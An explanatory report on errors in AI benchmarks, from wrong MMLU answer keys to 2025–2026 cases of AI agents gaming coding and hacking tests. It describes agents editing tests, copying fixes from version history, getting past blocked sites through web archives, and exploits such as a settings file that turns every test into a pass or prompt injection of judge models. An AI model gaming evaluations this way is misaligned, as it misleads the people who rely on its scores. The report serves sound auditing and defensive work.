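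Another change, the fall in GPT-4's human sexuality score from 91% to 43%, is too large for faulty questions to explain, since more than 80% of that subject's questions would have to be faulty. The original scores came from a separate leaderboard, so the drop is more likely due to a difference in how the two groups ran the test. The evidence for faulty questions is therefore stronger than the evidence for changed rankings.

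Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder re-examined MMLU in a preprint dated 1 December 2026. They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key.

The answer key was wrong in 63 of those cases, and the other six remain unresolved. MMLU-Redux had already identified 34 of the errors, and the other 29 were new. The models' shared answer was right for 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other.

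Correcting those 61 keys would raise each of the 12 models' scores on the 5,406 questions by 1.1 points without changing their ranking, because the models all gave the same answers to those 61 questions. A wrong key can change the ranking only if the models disagree on the question, and this method is designed to skip such questions. It also missed 51 of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected.

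Agreement among models can also mislead. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two models were both wrong on a benchmark of questions about images, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with about 27% expected if their errors were unrelated. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers often agreed on questions from three medical benchmarks, but 13–22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement is useful for finding suspicious answer keys with little effort, but people still have to check them, as Yue and Vance did.

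### Why known errors stayed in use

MMLU-Redux had been public for more than two years when Yue and Vance published, yet its corrections had not replaced MMLU's original answer key. One reason is that Gema and colleagues published their findings alongside the test and left its labels unchanged. MMLU-Redux also covers only about 40% of the questions, so it could not replace the full test on its own.

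Checking the rest would be expensive. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong cites the cost of manual auditing as the reason for developing a way to detect flawed questions automatically. Gema and colleagues also tried to automate error detection and found it difficult.

Comparability with earlier results probably mattered too. A developer that switched to a corrected answer key could not compare its new score with years of published ones unless someone had kept the older models' answers and could regrade them.

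Developers also had little to gain, because corrections often change every model's score by a similar amount. In *From Small to Large* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions, and a second check upheld 125 of its objections. Removing those questions raised all 12 models' scores by two to three points. The only change in ranking was between two models that had been tied.

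That is a reasonable argument for leaving a flawed test alone if people mainly want to know which model is best, but a poor one if they need the score itself, for example to judge whether a model has reached a certain level.

It also weakens as models improve. If about 6% of the questions are faulty, a model that already scores above 90% may have few genuine mistakes left to fix, and much of the remaining difference between models may come from errors in the answer key. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that disputed answers were concentrated among the questions models failed. In a test of questions about pictures, it counted an answer as disputed if at most three of ten human annotators had given it. 13% of all questions were disputed, compared with 53% of those that every model failed.

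### Where researchers can publish a correction

Machine-learning researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a public archive, often before peer review. Authors can replace a paper with a new version at any time. If they withdraw it, a notice becomes the newest version. In both cases, readers can still open the earlier versions. arXiv has no editor who decides whether a finding is still reliable. A critic who finds an error can write to the authors or post a separate paper.

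Old figures also stay in circulation after an author changes them. Kapoor and Narayanan's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), reported 329 papers affected by leakage, while the journal version reported 294.

The ACL Anthology, the main online library for research on language processing, handles corrections more like a journal does. It can attach an erratum to a paper, or make a revised version the default copy while keeping the original. If an error invalidates the main findings, the Anthology can mark the paper as retracted and leave it available with a warning.

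Machine-learning conferences have no common procedure for correcting published papers. Each year's paper-selection committee normally disbands after the meeting, so a reader who finds an error three years later may be able to contact only the authors.

All of these channels correct papers, but MMLU's faulty answer keys are in a data file. A researcher can download that file and run the test without seeing the paper or a notice attached to it.

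MLPerf, a family of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. It has a procedure for correcting results. Companies that submit results must provide enough code for others to reproduce them, and each must review at least one other company's submission before publication. A reviewer who objects must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. A committee then decides whether the submitter must fix the problem, and it can ask for the entry to be withdrawn if the fix is inadequate.

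Under the MLPerf rules in place by 2024, any member of MLCommons can still object by email after publication. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the complaint and explain their reasons if they reject it. Otherwise, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a brief report that includes the submitter's response. The committee uses the report to decide whether to investigate further. The rules set a threshold for published results from a non-compliant submission: fixing the problem must reduce performance by more than 5%.

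MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* page links its results table to a public log of later changes. MLCommons also has some control over how companies advertise their results because it owns the MLPerf name. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who quotes a score that MLCommons has not reviewed to disclose that the score is unverified.

The procedure has gaps. Outsiders cannot file an objection, the investigator's report stays confidential, and the threshold covers only results that were too high. The procedure works partly because every entry includes its code and the submitters are competitors with a commercial reason to read it. The scores in a developer's launch announcement rarely come with code.

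## 2025: AI agents exploit their tests and the first scores are withdrawn

An AI agent works inside a computer with files, a command line and often an internet connection, any of which can lead it to a test's answers. An image classifier taking the ImageNet test has no such access, because it only receives a photograph and returns a label. As models became better at working as agents in 2025, evaluators found more and more passes that had little to do with the skill being tested.

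METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reported in January 2025 that models had edited tests and scoring code or found the reference answers. Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark questions online. When it blocked their access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. CAISI cites both findings and suggests that training may contribute to this behavior. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. A model that passes an automatic test through a loophole gets the same reward as one that does the work.

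Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that a model can pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in more than half of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The wrong labels in ImageNet left the ranking of models mostly unchanged, but if the strongest models are the best at finding loopholes, errors will tend to be concentrated at the top of a leaderboard.

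### Sakana's impossibly fast programs

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, the small programs that do calculations on a graphics chip. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted Sakana's claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

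The typical speedup was much smaller. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, tested the system on the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250.

Readers who ran the published kernels could not reproduce the large speedups. Within days, Sakana posted a notice on X admitting that its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana credited a user called main_horse, among others, apologised and promised a revision. *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of notes on the project, includes a copy of the notice dated 22 February. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a trade press article, was updated on 24 February to include the admission.

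Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes several tricks of this kind. In one, the kernel does nothing, so it runs very fast, and it passes because the grader reads its output from memory that still holds the right answer. In another, the model writes a kernel but never uses it, leaving the calculation to existing code. The lab, which created KernelBench, changed the tasks and tests in response.

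Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. Its average speedup was 3.13 times, but this fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some false speedups had reached 50 to 120 times.

These numbers are not a direct correction of the February ones, because the later system used different language models, the set of tasks was smaller, and the researchers reported an average instead of a median. The change to an average is important because one false speedup of 100 times raises the average of 200 tasks by about 0.5 but would hardly move the median. The original median may therefore have been roughly right even though the advertised gains of 10 to 100 times were not reliable.

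Unlike Reinhart and Rogoff in their erratum, Sakana never put the old and new figures side by side. The web address of the original announcement now leads to the abstract of *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, with no correction notice. The older project page by Lange and colleagues still lists speedups of up to 381 times, also without a warning. Someone who missed the post on X could easily repeat the old claim.

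### Meta's special version of Llama 4

The next prominent case, which involved no loophole, began on 5 April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, which put it in second place. On LMArena, people read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and a formula similar to chess ratings turns the votes into scores.

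Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which differed from the version people could download. Users soon noticed the difference because the model on LMArena wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena's maintainers then published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head comparisons for others to inspect. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They also added Meta's public version, which entered the ranking at 32nd.

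The votes for the experimental model were genuine, so a regrade would not have changed the score. The problem was the name listed beside it, which led readers to credit a public model with the performance of a private one. This comes close to cheating by the submitter, although Meta had disclosed, but not prominently, that it used a special version. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test sets.

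LMArena's maintainers said that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected from companies, and that they would update it to support fair and reproducible evaluations. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had also privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release. This resembled Baidu's repeated testing in 2015, except that LMArena openly allowed private testing. Its maintainers disputed several of the paper's conclusions and defended private testing as a way to find out which models people prefer.

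### Measuring the faults in benchmarks

Outside researchers had exposed problems with Sakana's and Meta's results one at a time. In July 2025 Zhu and colleagues examined benchmarks more systematically, using the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions about task validity and outcome validity. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found serious problems in eight. They also used it to find the errors in OSWorld and τ-bench described earlier.

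KernelBench, one of the ten, checked correctness on too narrow a range of inputs. The researchers estimated that it overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. They also showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, by tampering with the tests, without completing any of the jobs.

The 31 points are an estimate of how far actual results were wrong, while the 100% is how far an agent could push the score by using the loophole. The 100% is not evidence that any published model had done so. Zhu and colleagues also described the relative errors as reaching up to 100%, which is easy to misread as a typical error.

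The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark that some of its members had helped build, and cut the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

Weak tests can inflate scores without any attempt to exploit them, because a model may make an ordinary mistake, such as an incomplete repair, that the tests miss. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench. They found 345 patches that had passed the original tests without properly fixing the bug. Correcting these results affected 24.4% of the leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers had judged solvable.

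Errors in an answer key, by contrast, usually lower scores. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI compiled Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in many academic subjects. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that develops AI for science, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with its own literature-search agent and human experts. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them.

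One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key listed oganesson, so a more conventional answer would have been marked wrong. Scientists have made only a few atoms of this element, each of which decayed almost at once, and they expect it to be a solid at room temperature.

FutureHouse blamed the way the exam's organisers had collected questions. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models answered incorrectly. A question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. The organisers also told reviewers that they did not need to fully verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

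The exam's maintainers responded by commissioning another expert review of the chemistry and biology questions. It found a disagreement rate of about 18%, and they announced that they would revise the questions on a rolling basis. The 18% and 29% estimates may differ partly because experts can disagree about an ambiguous question without agreeing that its answer is false. If 18% of the answers were wrong, someone who answered every question in these subjects correctly would score about 82%, and if 29% were wrong, about 71%. Leading models scored only about 25% on the whole exam in mid-2025, so this limit on scores became more important as they improved.

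### Answers in the version history

Coding benchmarks had a different problem, caused by how programmers store their work. Most projects use Git, which records every change to the code with a short explanation. SWE-bench packages each project's unrepaired code and the software it needs in a container that the agent can explore.

Reading a project's history is a normal way to investigate a bug. But if the container also holds records from after the bug was fixed, the agent has information the original programmer didn't have, and it may find that programmer's fix.

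On 3 September 2025 Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported this leak in issue 465 on SWE-bench's GitHub page. His examples included runs by Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. In some runs, the agent searched through later changes, recognised the repair and copied it.

SWE-bench's maintainers said they had already written code to remove the later history, but it had missed some records. They began distributing repaired containers. One maintainer estimated that the leak had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs, and others said that only recent models seemed to exploit it.

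This estimate was plausible but weak, because the maintainers had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check past trajectories. New containers protected only future scores. To make earlier scores easier to check, the maintainers started work on a website for searching the stored logs.

### CAISI reads its old logs

A more careful count followed in December 2025, when CAISI published a review of logs from its earlier evaluations. There were far too many logs for people to read, so CAISI used language models to look for cheating. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each reviewing model received the full trajectory, the score, the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating, then rated its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI kept cases that averaged at least 5 across several models, and people then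 checked every successful case included in the results.

| Benchmark | How the agent passed | Models involved |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking exercises | Found the secret string or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 (three cases), o3 (one) |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the code online | o3 (two tasks) |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | o4-mini (five tasks) |
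| CVE-Bench, 15 hacking tasks | Produced the required effect without using the intended security flaw | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

The cases in the table come from CAISI, whose reviewers also looked for the leak that Kahn had reported. They found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes to several projects, but never the official solution to the task it was working on. This supports the maintainers' view that the leak had little effect on scores at the time, though CAISI examined only five models on this benchmark, with one attempt per task.

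An overall rate can understate how much a single model gained. Hamin and Edelman reported online code lookup in 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs, but both cases were from o3 and accounted for 0.4 percentage points of its score on 498 tasks. The five suspect passes by o4-mini accounted for one percentage point of its score. Removing one model's suspect passes would change the gap between it and the other models by the same amount.

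Cybench is more sensitive to false passes because it has only 40 exercises. With one attempt at each, a single false pass would add 2.5 points. The exercises come from old competitions in which the agent breaks into a system to find a secret string, and many past competitors have published their solutions. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left one exercise's secret string in a configuration file, where agents found it. An inflated score on Cybench makes a model look more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

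Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess Cybench's secret strings, some in most of their attempts, and none succeeded. Other models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the grader restores the original tests before scoring. Such behaviour may matter to someone deciding whether to trust a model, but the score does not need to change.

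The review also found a problem with CAISI's procedures. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install software, while other evaluators ran it without. The two sets of scores would therefore have been measured under different conditions even if no agent had cheated. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a preferred setting, and CAISI learned of the difference from the other evaluators' published trajectories.

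CAISI responded by moving its coding evaluations fully offline. For hacking tests, it allowed agents to install software and visit approved websites. It also rewrote instructions that had been unclear or too strict. One had forbidden agents to look up any further details about a security flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download and study the vulnerable program. Its report gave the rate of cheating for each benchmark but no corrected scores for the models.

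### The same leak in 2026

Repairing a container helps only those who use the new copy. At the start of 2026 the Chinese developer IQuestLab released a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, and reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The result was striking because much larger models scored about the same as this one, which has 40 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

IQuestLab had also published its trajectories. Within days, users on X found that the model had been reading later changes in the version history. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a technical review, IQuestLab had used outdated containers that still had the leak. The lab reran the evaluation in the official environment and published a new score of 76.2%.

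IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) and its updated project page, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, both give the lower figure of 76.2%. The project page does not mention the earlier score or explain why it changed. The account of the fall from 81.4% therefore depends on secondary sources, and someone who read only the project page would not know that the score had been corrected.

The drop equals 26 fewer passes on 500 tasks. In *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks*, hrbrmstr reports that nearly a quarter of the trajectories had exploited the history, which would be about 120 tasks. Both figures could be right, because an agent might search the history without finding the fix, or copy the fix for a bug it could have solved anyway. Counting every trajectory that exploited the history as a failure would have lowered the score far more than the rerun did.

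The 5.2-point drop in the rerun could be within the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. IQuestLab used a setting that makes a model's answers less random, so chance probably mattered less than usual. But one run before the repair and one after it cannot show exactly how many points the leak added.

The American company Poolside found the leak before publishing a score. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe how a version of Poolside's Laguna M.1 model, still in training, improved by 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with a similar design. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model had not improved on other tests.

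Before publishing a score that it would have had to withdraw, Poolside discovered that its agent had been finding solutions in the version history. The company removed the later records from its containers, reported the flaw to the benchmarks' maintainers and offered them its fixes. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 49.2% on SWE-Bench Pro for the finished model, averaged over four runs in repaired containers. The 15-point gap between this score and the earlier one does not measure the effect of the leak, because the two scores come from different stages of training.

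It also corrected faults that could lower scores, and listed the changes task by task. Some tests depended on websites that no longer responded properly, and one rejected valid solutions because they left an extra file in a folder. Poolside allowed three hours per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and supplied 32 processors and 48 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic had shown in experiments that generous resources can make that test easier.

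These changes make Laguna's scores a better measure of Laguna itself, but harder to compare with other models' scores. Poolside took most of the competing figures from announcements by other companies, which may not have repaired the same tasks, removed the same leaks or provided the same resources. A rival's score could therefore be too high because of leakage or too low because of broken tasks, and nobody could tell which without that model's trajectories.

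After the history was removed, the agent tried to find answers in the original projects on GitHub. When Poolside blocked that site, the agent searched web archives and collections of published software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a stricter setup that removes later history and cuts off network access. Poolside could not cut off access everywhere, because some tasks require downloads and customers expect agents to search the web.

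Research can also be hard to distinguish from cheating. In one Terminal-Bench task, Poolside's agent had to reconstruct a program that draws a realistic image. The agent found a well-known program of the same type on its author's website. This program was not a direct solution, but it gave the agent ideas. Adams and colleagues declined to dismiss this as cheating, since programmers often solve problems by finding similar ones that others have already solved.

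Telling the agent not to copy solutions reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. It also let evaluators fairly mark an attempt as a failure when the agent copied anyway, because the agent had clearly broken a rule. For the final scores, Poolside used a language model to search every run for known forms of reward hacking and had people review the results. They found no significant cases, although Adams and colleagues caution that a language-model judge can catch only the kinds of cheating its designers already know about.

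## Spring and summer 2026: audits of many benchmarks at once

In 2025 Zhu and colleagues checked ten benchmarks by hand. By May 2026 a single team had covered 168, because AI agents were doing most of the reading. An automated auditor is usually a coding agent that receives a copy of a benchmark, a list of known types of flaw, and instructions to cite evidence for each problem it reports. Some auditors read only the tasks and the grading code, while others also read trajectories, which show what models did.

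The 2026 audits examined whether agents could cheat on a benchmark, whether they did cheat in real runs, and how much scores change once the flaws are fixed. A bad result on one of these questions does not imply a bad result on the others.

### Exploits built to order

In April 2026 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used an auditing agent on 13 popular benchmarks. It wrote 45 working exploits, programs that earn an inflated or perfect score without doing the task. WebArena, which tests whether agents can use websites, kept its reference answers in a file that an agent could open. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a fast financial calculation written in C. Its tests checked that the C functions existed but never ran them, so a solution could pass with dummy functions and use a standard Python library for the arithmetic.

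*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presented BenchJack, a benchmark auditor. It first sets up the benchmark and maps the points where the grader handles anything the agent can change, then searches for eight types of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit and keeps revising it to raise the score. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

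| Type of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can interfere with grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution in a file or online |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code or data that the agent controls |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's answer persuades a judge model to raise the score |
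| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it contains the expected keywords |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes test results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers it does not need, such as unrestricted internet access |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them. The exploit for SWE-bench Verified is nine lines long. The grader restores the original test files before scoring but leaves new files in place. An agent can therefore add a settings file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass.

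Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is, because one flaw in the grader matters more than dozens of bugs in single tasks.

As with the 100% exploit of SWE-Lancer, these results do not show that any released model's score was too high. BenchJack could read the grading code, and its only goal was to exploit that code. Models without that access find fewer loopholes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, told to cheat but not shown the graders, found shortcuts in 409 of 1,860 command-line tasks (22%).

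A benchmark may also have loopholes that models don't exploit. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, the official versions of all four agent benchmarks Poolside used were exploitable, but the company found no significant hacking in its own runs after it removed the version history.

### Why one round of repairs was not enough

Wang, Li and colleagues also paired BenchJack with a second agent that repaired the flaws. After one round of repairs, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. The benchmarks that were hard to repair had riskier designs, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, which a small patch cannot fix.

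The researchers continued with the four more secure benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks in each were exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any in WebArena or OSWorld. This does not prove that the benchmarks are secure, because the attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and may have missed the same loopholes.

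Luo, Luu and colleagues at the evaluation company Scale AI had a similar problem with a single task in SWE-bench Pro, described in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026). After they blocked a leak of version history, the recorded exploit failed when they replayed it. But in one of seven new runs, the agent read a hidden test from another copy in the same container.

They recommend rerunning models after every repair, partly to check that an honest solution is still possible. In a robot-modelling task, three models had passed by downloading a description of the robot. After internet access was blocked, only one of nine new attempts passed.

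### Cheating in real runs

Auditors have to read trajectories to find out whether agents used the loopholes. The research group DebugML did this in an April 2026 survey, *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*. DebugML also supplied most of the 1,000 runs in Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a labelled collection of Terminal-Bench 2 trajectories for testing cheat detectors.

The harness leaked the answer in 469 of those runs, and the model exploited the task itself in another 373. Of the rest, 154 were clean and four were refusals. The collection exists to give detectors examples of cheating, so these proportions don't show how common cheating is.

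The distinction between the harness and the model matters when assigning blame. ForgeCode's agent, for instance, starts by writing a file of notes for its own use. Terminal-Bench's maintainers found that in several runs the agent had downloaded the solution and put it in that file, and they rescored those runs.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a broader audit, covering 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. Its tool, HackDetect, filters each log for suspicious events and passes them to a judge model. The judge normally counts a run as misleading only if there is evidence that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. Opening a hidden file is therefore not enough if the agent ignores the contents. The judge also counts runs in which the grader gives full marks to an empty submission, even if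 the agent did nothing dishonest.

HackDetect flagged 431 runs, or 18%. Of these, 331 came from one benchmark, Frontier Science, where agents often found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. Searching for a paper is ordinary research, but a benchmark can't measure independent reasoning when agents look up the solutions.

On the other benchmarks, HackDetect flagged 100 of 1,891 runs, or 5%. The team had picked these runs from five benchmarks because the runs looked suspicious, so even 5% is not a typical rate. On Terminal-Bench, where BenchJack could exploit nearly every task, HackDetect confirmed a problem in only four of 52 suspicious runs.

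Luo and colleagues found much higher rates for some newer models. They examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks, using one judge model to classify each run and another to challenge the verdict. A confirmed violation required evidence that the model knowingly used a specific trick that affected its grade, or was meant to. The table shows their results for SWE-bench Pro, covering only tasks that all the models in a comparison had passed. A task counts against a model if any of that model's passing attempts broke the rules.

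| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11.1% |

Fable 5.1 passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, but this explains little of the improvement. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's rate was still 67%. Most of the decline came from fewer searches of the version history. Luo and colleagues had not given every model the same access to that history or to the internet, so they do not attribute the improvement to better model behavior.

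### Scores that rise when auditors remove tasks

The audit of 168 benchmarks looked mainly for broken tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), which gathers each task's instructions, environment and tests. ABA then estimates whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the instructions, could reliably produce a solution that the tests accept. An issue is major if it is a gap that no amount of expertise could fill, or a test that does not match the task. It is minor if a competent developer could work around it with some effort.

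ABA reported major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. The rate was 42% for safety benchmarks and 13% for mathematics, where most answers are numbers that software can check. Some of the best-known benchmarks had lower rates than average. ABA found major issues in 21 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and five of Terminal-Bench 2's 89 when it read only the task files, and it found more when it could also read trajectories.

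Wang, Bianchi and colleagues then used the trajectory-based findings to recalculate five leaderboards without the flagged tasks. Average scores rose on all five, by about ten points overall when they removed tasks with either major or minor issues. The table shows the top entry on two of the leaderboards.

| Leaderboard and top entry | Published score | Without major issues | Without major or minor issues |
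|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2: Codex with GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

These increases are not evidence that the tasks were broken, because removing any failed tasks raises a score. A score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified means 396 passes and 104 failures, and removing any 64 of the failures would raise the score to 90.8% (396/436). An auditor that flagged tasks only because they were difficult would produce a similar rise.

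The team tested a simple version of this objection, that ABA flags any task it sees an agent fail. ABA also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, so its findings do not merely repeat the score. But it may still report more flaws in difficult tasks than in easy ones. A stronger test would be to repair the flagged tasks and rerun the models, which should start to pass if the flaws had caused the failures.

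The smaller increase, from removing only the tasks with major issues, is easier to defend. By ABA's definition, a competent developer can solve a task with a minor issue, so removing those tasks too may remove real difficulty as well as ambiguity.

Similar caution applies to the changes in ranking. When the team removed both kinds of issue, one SWE-bench Verified entry rose eight places and another fell eight. However, the recalculated scores from fourth to fifteenth place ran only from 88.3% to 87.5%, a smaller difference than the ordinary variation between runs.

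### Scores that fall when auditors recheck passes

Other auditors examine only runs that passed, so their corrections can only lower scores. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests for 4,487 passing solutions on five coding benchmarks. Each test had to check something the instructions required, and the benchmark's reference solution had to pass it. If the model's solution failed, a second agent checked whether the test was fair.

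TestJack rejected 34.4% of the passes. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 80.5% to 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 51.4% to 36.4% on SWE-bench Pro. The reference solution must pass the tests, so models don't lose credit for failing impossible ones. But this rule also means that the human-written reference never loses credit for requirements it missed, as models do. The lower scores are therefore a poor basis for comparing models with programmers.

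ABA and TestJack changed SWE-bench Verified scores in opposite directions because they looked for different kinds of fault. Their corrections cannot be added together because they used different models' runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers 150 runs that graders had marked as failures, so it could find only scores that were too low, whereas TestJack could find only scores that were too high.

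### Comparing scores with and without a shortcut

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, measured the effect of loopholes in SWE-bench Pro by removing the version history, blocking most internet access and running the same models again. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the score of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

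The small loss for Opus 4.6 suggests that the restrictions did not make the tasks much harder for an agent working honestly. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, the restrictions moved Composer 2.5 from ninth to last among 18 model settings.

Cursor also audited the original SWE-bench Pro trajectories and found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successful runs. As with IQuest-Coder, counting all of those runs as failures would have cut the score far more than the rerun did, to about 32% instead of 73%. The model could evidently solve many of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

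In five cases, Shao and colleagues subtracted the score supported by the intended skill from the score obtained through a shortcut, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Case | Gap |
|---|---|
| WildClawBench gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench had a loophole in its grader | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench's feedback revealed too much about the target | 0.835 |
| A causal-reasoning test listed its variables in causal order | 0.621 |
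| Frontier Science agents found and copied the source paper | 0.447 |

In the causal-reasoning test, an innocent-looking program exploited a flaw in the benchmark. The agent was supposed to work out from data which variables caused which, but causes always came before effects in the list of variables. The program considered only earlier variables as possible causes, which raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639.

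These gaps can't be used to estimate how inflated a typical published score is. Shao and colleagues built the causal-reasoning case as a test, and EdgeBench's developers reported two cases from building their benchmark. The other two cases came from runs on existing benchmarks, but WildClawBench's gap of 1.00 is for one faulty grade, not its whole leaderboard. For Frontier Science, the average was 0.850 in runs that closely matched the source paper and 0.403 in the others.

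### False accusations and missed faults

Auditors sometimes report flaws that aren't there. The usual measure of this is precision, the share of an auditor's findings that are correct. The results below come from checking auditors' findings against human judgements or labelled examples.

| Auditor | What the check covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ABA, reading task files only | 56 major issues | 73% correct, 91% at least partly correct |
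| ABA, reading task files only | 30 minor issues | 63% correct, 83% at least partly correct |
| ABA, also reading trajectories | 25 major issues in SWE-bench Verified | 92% correct, 96% at least partly correct |
| HackDetect | 53 Frontier Science runs | 29 of 31 accusations correct |
| Judge model tested by Harbor | 995 Terminal-Bench 2 runs | 366 of 368 accusations of reward hacking correct |
| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* | First 49 tasks with a reported hack | No false positives |

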